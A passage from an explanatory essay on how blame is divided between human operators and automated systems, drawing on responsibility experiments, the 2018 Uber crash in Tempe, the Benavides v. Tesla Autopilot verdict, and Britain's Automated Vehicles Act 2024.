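The model predicted the order of the four cases correctly, and the students' feelings followed the same order. But the weaker students overestimated their own ability and intervened far more than they should have when they worked with the better system. Their d′ with the system was only 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. An employer who saw only how often they overruled the system might have thought they were being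 diligent.

In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two systems that both had a d′ of 2.3. The first had a threshold based on the same weighting of errors as the students'. The second had a cautious threshold that caught 99.6 percent of defective items but also flagged 65 percent of good ones, and only about half of its red signals were right. The students' predicted share of the decision was 12 percent with the first system and 73 percent with the second, while their measured share was 43 and 85 percent. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also affects, perhaps unintentionally, how much of the judgement is left to the operator.

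Predicted and measured shares rose and fell together across the six group averages, with a correlation of 0.98, but their values were sometimes far apart. Both times that weaker students used a better system with the ordinary threshold, the measured share was more than three times the prediction.

The ratings in the table measure contribution, which people may not equate with responsibility. The students also rated whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible" for the classification. The weaker students who had used the better system gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, but rated their own contribution at 2.5. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but these students seem to have thought that a person can remain responsible for a job while contributing little to it.

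### Overseers with one option left

A designer can also reduce the operator's part in a decision by removing options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how this affects the operator's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Towards the end of each video the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a broken camera, and the overseer had seven seconds to choose among up to six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of these actions available and greyed out the rest. In the first nine videos exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth the drone crashed whatever the overseer did.

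Overseers with a single option felt less responsible for that crash than those in any other group, and felt that they had done less to cause it and had been less able to foresee it. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference, even though, by the entropy measure, a free choice among six options is worth 2.58 bits and a choice between two is worth 1 bit. Having some choice seems to affect how responsible people feel more than the number of options does.

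The single-option group did not blame the developer more than the others did. Its view of the AI is less clear, because Faas and colleagues report a significant difference from the six-option group in one place and say in another that the ratings did not change.

No overseer in the experiment could have prevented the last crash, yet those with several options felt more responsible for it than those with one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference, to keep the overseer responsible. Their result suggests that such options would make overseers feel more responsible, so an operator's sense of guilt is weak evidence that she was at fault. The drone was simulated and the overseers were not professionals, so people in real jobs may feel differently.

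Employers still have a reason to restrict choice. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same experiment that people with one option made better and faster decisions but found the work less meaningful. The improvement depended on the AI being right in all of the first nine rounds, and cutting six options to four or two brought no significant gain. An employer who leaves the operator one option has taken the decision away from her and cannot fairly blame her when that option is wrong, unless she could have refused it and refusing would have helped.

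### Why a causal share is a poor measure of blame

The image reader in the earlier example misses 50 tumours in 10,000 scans, all of them behind the collarbone. Three radiologists know about this blind spot and have time to check it. One approves every result without reading it, another checks behind the collarbone and finds all 50 tumours, and the third overturns one result in ten at random.

| What the radiologist does | Results overturned | Tumours missed | All errors | Her share |
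|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Checks behind the collarbone | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Overturns results at random | 1,000 | 140 | 1,040 | 0.70 |

The formula counts everything unpredictable about an operator's choices as her contribution to the decision. A radiologist who neglects her job therefore has a measured share of zero, a careful one has a larger share, and one who acts on whims has the largest.

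Douer and Meyer partly answer this by treating the theoretical share as a benchmark. Here the benchmark would be about 0.10, and both careless radiologists are far from it. But the weaker students in the first experiment exceeded their benchmark by 34 percentage points while trying to do well, so a gap of that size doesn't prove carelessness.

Another way of measuring causation gives the opposite result for the radiologist who approves everything. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her choice became decisive. The radiologist makes the final decision on each scan, so N is zero and her responsibility for every missed tumour is 1. Douer and Meyer do not use this model because it applies to one known set of actions, whereas designers need an average over many uncertain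 cases. That is a sensible reason for a designer, but the older model is closer to what a court needs when it wants to know whether the radiologist could have prevented a particular harm.

A cheese factory in Israel shows why the difference matters. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, examined an alert that tells the control room when a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. Across 30 tanks, a false alert occurs about once a month, so an alert is right 99.975 percent of the time. Operators estimated that they could correctly judge for themselves whether a tank was empty about 90 percent of the time. When an operator doubts an alert, the chance that she is right is only 0.22 percent. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to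 look inside an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. When she is in doubt, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking. She should always obey the alert, so her causal share is zero.

The researchers asked five people at the factory about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator in the group thought this operator had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check it, which lost 15 minutes of production. Most of the five approved of his decision, but the supervisor and the finance chief still held him responsible for the loss, as they had when he obeyed the false alert.

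Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and compare them to a known bias towards blaming people instead of their circumstances. The managers had a better argument than this implies. The supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours, so this alert was far more likely to be false than an average one. The managers said the operator should have asked the supervisor, which would have been much easier than climbing the tank. The calculation left out that option, and an average of 99.975 percent cannot show that this alert was suspicious. Whether the operator is to blame depends on whether he knew, or could easily have found out, when the tank was last filled.

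Other observers do take the machine's role into account. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7. They still assigned the human a good deal of responsibility when the AI's part was large.

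### When nobody knows the error rates

Calculating the operator's share of a decision requires knowing how often the machine gives each answer and how the operator responds, and these patterns have to stay the same over time. But people learn and get tired, and developers update software. Douer and Meyer therefore recommend repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles, and testing how much it changes under different assumptions. They set aside the practice trials in their experiments for the same reason.

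This advice helps less with a tool that gives different results when repeating the same task. The formula still works if the tool has a stable error rate over thousands of runs, but somebody has to make those runs to find out. An operator who has used the tool a few dozen times cannot know its error rate, let alone how best to combine its output with her own judgement, yet the theoretical share is calculated as if she knew both.

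Small samples also make the measured share unreliable. In the example with equal numbers of yes and no, an operator who departs from the machine in 1 percent of cases has a true share of 0.08. Over 100 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that she never departs from it, and her measured share would then be zero. If she departs from it three times, her measured share will be about 0.19.

The theoretical calculation also assumes that, for any given case, the operator and the machine make their mistakes independently. This may not hold when a radiologist and an AI image reader look at the same scan, because a shadow that hides a tumour from one may well hide it from the other. The formula is also hard to apply to continuous actions such as steering. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that movement through space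 needs a different measure, and develops one based on how much an agent reduces the actions available to others.

### Judging a single accident

The share is an average over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer state that it does not assess a person's responsibility for one past event. Yet that is usually what people want to know. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and both heads of the equities team resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer ask whether those resignations were justified and propose two further measures for such cases.

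One measure is how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator. It compares three estimates of the probability of a threat, based on the machine's output alone, on her own observations alone, and on both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the one based on her observations alone, the larger her share. The other measure is how reasonable her choice was, given what she knew. It divides e raised to the expected value of her choice by e raised to the expected value of the best choice, so the best choice always scores 1.

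In one worked example, one item in five is a real threat. Taken alone, the machine's alarm makes a threat a little over 70 percent likely, while the operator's own observation makes it only 1 percent likely. Together they make it 8 percent likely. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed threat loses 20. Dismissing the alarm therefore earns 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6 points on average, while acting on it earns 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4. The operator dismisses it, but the threat turns out to be real. She contributed 79 percent of the information behind the mistake, but her decision scores 1 for reasonableness, so she did nothing wrong by overruling the machine.

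This is an improvement because it separates the quality of a decision from its result. But the reasonableness score depends on the units used for the payoffs. In the example, acting on the alarm scores practically zero. If the analyst divides every payoff by ten, which changes nothing about the situation, the same action scores 0.20. The score can show which choice was best, but its size means little unless somebody can justify the scale. The analyst still needs the machine's error rates. Douer and Meyer explain how to apply the measures to the UBS warning but do not calculate a result.

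A more serious problem is that both measures start from what the operator had observed when she decided. The radiologist who approves every scan unread has observed only that the machine cleared it, and 9,000 of its 9,050 cleared scans are healthy. On that evidence, approving is her best choice unless missing a tumour is more than 180 times as bad as a needless follow-up. She therefore scores 1 for reasonableness, even though she could have looked at the scan. Her ignorance is no better an excuse than John's would be if he had thrown away the treadmill's booklet.

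An investigator could fix this by adding "check behind the collarbone" to the list of possible actions. One check in 181 would find a tumour, so skipping it is unreasonable if finding a tumour is worth more than 181 checks. The investigator has no such quick check to add for the reader whose misses follow no pattern.

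## Crashes in Tempe and in Teslas on Autopilot

A court has to judge a single failure, and averages over many decisions help little with that. Crashes of partly automated cars can be studied more closely, because the cars record what their sensors detected, how the software responded and when the driver acted. The useful questions about each crash are whether the failure was of a known kind, whether anybody had told the driver about it, and how many seconds the driver had to act.

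### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

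The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

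| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
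| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

These changes mattered because the system discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. It had more than four seconds of data on something moving steadily across the road, but it treated the object as new each time the label changed. When the system kept a label long enough to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Uber had also not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

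The system's relabelling of the pedestrian was a sign of trouble, much as two different answers about the same scan would be. An alert based on it could have reached Vasquez several seconds before the impact, though such alerts might have been so frequent that operators began to ignore them. Nothing on the car's tablet showed her that the labels were changing.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after recognising an emergency, so that the software could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a set limit. Because it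 could not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph.

Volvo had built collision warning and emergency braking into the car, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard XC90 would either have avoided the collision or slowed substantially.

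### What Uber and its operator knew

In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In the remaining two, the test car hit something. It struck a bent post in one, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had swerved away from oncoming traffic. Nobody could have predicted from this record that the system would fail to recognise a woman with a bicycle.

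Other evidence supports Uber's case better. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber had therefore prepared its operators for a hazard that it had not designed its software to expect. Operators also learned about the system's limitations, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anybody told them it discarded an object's history. Both the company and the operator knew about the hazard, but only the company was in a position to know why the software would handle it badly.

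Uber also had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because managers seldom checked the in-car videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Uber still cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's videos. She had never been reprimanded, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

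On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she had not.

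The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. That was probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But an operator who was only a little slow to notice her might have hit her too.

Vasquez could not have known that the software would mistake Herzberg for a bicycle, but anybody watching the road would have seen a person walking into the car's path. A tool's unpredictability is a good excuse for a radiologist who has to choose which scans to re-read, but a much weaker one for an operator whose whole job is to keep watching and who deliberately looks away.

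The NTSB described the Uber operator's distraction in Tempe as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and research volunteers do miss failures within half an hour of watching a machine that usually works. But their attention drifted to other tasks they had been assigned, whereas she started a television show before leaving the garage. The research is a stronger argument for blaming Uber than for excusing her, because Uber put her alone in the car at night, on a loop she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode, and rarely checked whether she was watching.

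When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed nearly all of this. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts the operator when she looks away for several seconds. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These changes show that Uber could overcome the obstacles it had cited.

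The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight among the contributing factors. Under its regulations, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The next year prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

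### Whom people blame when driver and car both err

The outcome in Tempe also fits experimental findings on public opinion, though prosecutors have their own legal reasons for charging one party and not another. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

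A car with a human backup who could have prevented the crash will normally crash only when both fail, which is the situation in which people discount the machine's mistake. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would let makers of faulty automation off too lightly, and suggested that federal law, rather than verdicts, might have to set safety standards. However, their participants read only short descriptions, not the weeks of evidence a jury hears about what the company knew.

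### The crash in Key Largo

A Miami jury heard such evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued five weeks before the verdict, sets out the facts the two sides agreed on.

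On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane road with almost no street lighting. The cruise control would not go above 45 mph on such a road, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, he was trying to book a flight by phone with an airline. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

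McGee's foot on the accelerator later became central to the case. Pressing the pedal overrode the cruise control, including its braking, but Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether the pedal had also disabled the separate emergency braking. They agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but that it did not sound a warning about them or apply the emergency brakes.

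McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds, several times as long as the operator in Tempe had.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at signs or traffic lights, and that noticing them was his job. But he also said he had thought it would help him avoid collisions, and that if a parked car was in the way, "it would stop and not hit it". He had probably watched videos online, including one in which Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel. Tesla had once released a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

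The driver's mistake about parked cars may explain why he felt safe enough to reach for the phone, but it doesn't excuse him for missing the stop sign. He knew the car would not stop there by itself, and if he had stopped, he would not have reached the Tahoe. His foresight was as specific as the knowledge condition could reasonably require for this crash.

McGee had also received many reminders to pay attention. If a driver ignores enough warnings, Autopilot switches itself off, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

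This record counts against both McGee and Tesla. McGee knew the system required his attention and repeatedly failed to give it, and even the plaintiffs' expert conceded that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash. But Tesla had recorded the same strikeouts, and in the three months it had to act before the crash, it neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

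### Tesla's case against sharing the blame

Tesla told the jury that this was an ordinary crash caused by a distracted driver, the kind that has happened "since cellphones were invented", in the words of a statement reported by Fortune (2025). Tesla (2025) gave its fullest argument in a motion to overturn the verdict, and several of its points are hard to answer.

McGee was pressing the accelerator, and according to Tesla, no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions while the driver did so. Tesla also says it tested that year's top-rated cars and found none that could have avoided the collision. Emergency braking was then meant for rear-end collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for hitting the side of a car parked off the road at night. Tesla says the Model S detected the Tahoe only through a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future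 features and was not connected to the brakes.

Tesla also argued that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would react to hazards that did not exist, which could cause other accidents and teach drivers to ignore its warnings. Uber gave a similar reason for delaying the brakes in Tempe. Tesla's position is stronger because Uber switched off a working braking system, while Tesla had not added a system that, according to its evidence, no company was selling yet.

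Tesla's remaining points concern what would have happened if Autopilot had been different. The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have disabled Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road, where the owner's manual said it was not intended to be used. Tesla replied that McGee drove that road every week and had braked for that sign himself dozens of times. The plaintiffs also said that a camera should have checked where he was looking. Tesla called this speculation, since people drop phones and look for them in all kinds of cars. As for warnings, McGee admitted that he had never read the manual, and under Florida law an inadequate warning cannot have caused an accident if the person did not read it.

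According to the court's order, McGee received no further alerts between the message about braking and the crash, except a visual one when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. Tesla's motion instead lists one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. Even by Tesla's count, none of the alerts identified the junction or the parked car. They would have reminded McGee to watch the road, which he already knew he had to do.

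Tesla also warned that liability could reduce safety in general. A safety feature may make a few reckless drivers bolder while protecting many others, and if the maker has to pay for what the reckless ones do, it has a reason to leave the feature out. This worry is reasonable when applied to liability for emergency braking, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about strikeouts, because making a driver wait longer to get Autosteer back would not take any protection away from careful drivers.

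The strikeouts also seem to be the strongest evidence against Tesla's claim that McGee was the *sole* cause. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, said that the crash would not have happened if Tesla had disabled Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. Their other expert, Mary Cummings, thought that the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. Tesla is right, as both experts admitted, that he might have reached for his phone anyway. But a driver whose car is not steering itself has to keep looking up to stay on the road, so assuming that he would have behaved the same way is at least as speculative.

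The plaintiffs had to show that a defect contributed substantially, but not that Tesla was the only cause or even the main one. They argued that manufacturers have a duty to guard against foreseeable carelessness. On this view, McGee's inattention does not clear Tesla if Autopilot predictably produces that kind of inattention.

### Whether Tesla could foresee inattentive drivers

There was good evidence before the crash that it could. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Williston, Florida, and the NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention. According to the court's order, Tesla did not respond. Tesla contends that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration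 (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later rejected the recommendations.

NHTSA's investigation nevertheless reached similar conclusions. It found that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, while the system's ability to steer and manage speed encouraged greater confidence. The regulator called this a mismatch of "weak usage controls and high control authority". It found crashes across all versions of Tesla's hardware in which drivers took evasive action late or not at all. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

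Its findings on how long hazards were visible are useful for judging drivers. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of these drivers could have reacted if they had been looking, which makes it harder to excuse any one of them. But when so many drivers fail in the same way with the same product, the maker can also predict their carelessness and plan for it. The overall pattern can therefore be good evidence about the design, even if it is weak evidence about a particular driver.

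Tesla recalled the cars to strengthen the warnings and controls, but still did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, and noted 20 crashes in recalled cars. Most of these findings came long after April 2019, so they are better evidence that the problem was real than that Tesla knew about it when it sold McGee his car. The 2017 recommendations and McGee's own strikeouts are more relevant to what Tesla knew at the time.

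### A name that can mislead

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", saying it suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that other carmakers tend to use words such as "assist", which imply that the driver and the system work together. In a case brought by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, an administrative law judge also found Tesla's use of the name misleading. The department adopted the decision in December 2025.

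A tool's name matters to its operator's blame because it is part of what she has been told about the tool, and often the only part she is sure to have read. A maker that puts the limitations in an electronic manual and the promise in the name can expect more people to remember the promise. Public statements can have a similar effect. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe.

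There is less evidence about how many drivers the name confused. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. Cummings admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. McGee said he knew the car was not self-driving and did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy it. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the American law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the judge rebuked the plaintiffs' lawyers for quoting Musk out of context.

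In this case, a misleading name is therefore a better reason for regulation than for excusing the driver. A regulator can forbid a name that would confuse 7 percent of drivers, because that is many people in a large fleet. A driver who wants to be excused has to show that the name confused him and that his mistake led to the crash. McGee can argue this about parked cars but not about the stop sign.

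### The verdict and the appeal

According to the law firm WSHB, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims before trial, including one of defective manufacture. She let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee was not a defendant, because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla had to pay only its 33 percent share, $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

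Tesla could have paid much less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Tesla refused.

Jurors hear the evidence and settle on percentages that seem fair to them rather than calculating them from a formula, so "67 percent" doesn't measure how much McGee contributed or how much he deserves blame. The verdict does show that jurors who had heard about the phone, the pedal and the 11 seconds still thought the company bore a substantial part of the responsibility. They assigned more of it to the driver, as Awad and colleagues would have expected.

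The punitive damages required a separate finding, by clear and convincing evidence, of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for people's lives or safety. A company can be grossly negligent even when it is the smaller cause of a crash, because the percentages divide up the harm while punitive damages depend on the company's conduct. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) is therefore wrong to argue that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. A better objection is that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough. Tesla points out that in *Tesla v. Banner*, also from 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages on what Tesla considers nearly identical evidence.

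Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would be about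 $128 million and would reduce the total to roughly $170 million, but it would not change the finding of who was at fault.

Electrek also reports that Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 for violations she called "willful". The company had denied having certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher recovered them. To decide whether a driver could have foreseen and prevented a failure, a court needs to know what the car detected, what it displayed and when. The manufacturer usually holds that information and has an interest in the driver being blamed. If it withholds the data, the car's failures will be harder to prove than the driver's mistakes.

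### Why an injured driver would usually recover nothing

Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so their own conduct did not reduce what Tesla owed them. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, his own fault would have counted against him. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most US states, a driver found 67 percent at fault would collect nothing.

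The reason is comparative fault, the practice of dividing responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. States apply it in different ways. Under a "pure" rule, an injured person's compensation falls in proportion to her own share of the fault. Most states have a "modified" rule, which works in the same way up to a threshold of about half and pays nothing above it. A few still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault at all can defeat the claim. Suppose a driver suffers $10 million of harm in a crash for which the carmaker is also partly at fault:

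| Rule | Driver 49% at fault | Driver 67% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $5.1 million | $3.3 million |
| Modified comparative fault | $5.1 million | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Florida itself switched to a modified rule in 2023, after these plaintiffs had sued.

One argument for the threshold is that many people think it wrong for someone mainly to blame for an accident to collect money from someone less to blame. But the threshold turns a rough estimate into an all-or-nothing decision. If a jury raises the driver's share from 49 to 51 percent, a difference no evidence is precise enough to justify, the driver in the example loses $5.1 million.

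The modified rule also weakens the pressure on manufacturers. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, according to Marquette. If juries generally divided the fault as this one did, Tesla would owe nothing in most of those cases, even though each jury had found that its design contributed to the death. The driver would bear the whole loss, as in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, and Tesla would owe damages mainly when the car hurt somebody else.

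Few cases reach a verdict. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Tesla has settled other cases, including one just before trial with the family of a driver who had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. More claims ended in settlements in 2026. A settlement can compensate a family sooner and with less risk than a trial, but it gives later drivers and courts no finding about whether the driver or the design was at fault.

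### Prosecuting the driver

A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty and cannot divide responsibility by percentage. In these cases the defendant has been the driver.

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Gardena, California, when the car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely available driver-assistance system. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

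Autopilot was known not to respond to traffic lights at that time, and Tesla's instructions required the driver to stay ready to take over. Six minutes without braking is not suspicious on an open freeway, but it is much harder to explain at the end of one, where any driver knows there will be a junction. The driver's hand on the wheel also shows why Tesla's attention check was weak, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. According to Tesla, McGee also had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds.

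In 2026, a Tesla crashed in Katy, Texas, with its accelerator fully pressed, and the driver now faces charges. McGee had pressed his accelerator lightly enough to leave Autosteer working, so he and the car were both driving. A fully pressed accelerator is much stronger evidence that the driver was responsible, provided that the data are right and his foot pressed it. In that case, it matters little how well he could have predicted the automation's behaviour, because he was overriding it.

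Vasquez and Aziz Riad received sentences that were light for fatal crashes, perhaps because the judges gave some weight to the cars' automation. A judge can reduce a driver's sentence for that reason but cannot sentence a company that prosecutors have not charged. In Britain, users of cars authorised as self-driving will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives. That immunity would not have covered Vasquez, McGee or Aziz Riad, because they still had to supervise their cars.

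## Britain's law on who answers for a self-driving car

Britain has tried to settle much of the question of responsibility in advance, whereas the American verdicts divided it only after people had died. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat stops being answerable for how an approved car drives once its self-driving feature is on, and a named company answers instead. The Act builds on a four-year review by two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which gave their reasons in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The Act's main provisions are not yet in force, so no car has this approval.

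### The test for the car

The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a car only if it passes the "self-driving test", which requires that its maker intends it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The minister judges each car for particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for a city centre.

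The law needs a standard for what counts as driving "safely". When the Law Commissions consulted on three options, 24 of 89 respondents preferred a car safer than the average human driver, 22 preferred one as safe as a competent and careful driver, and 5 preferred one as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents. The rest suggested variations or something else. The first two options differ a great deal, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or distracted. Parliament chose the second, stricter option and required the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

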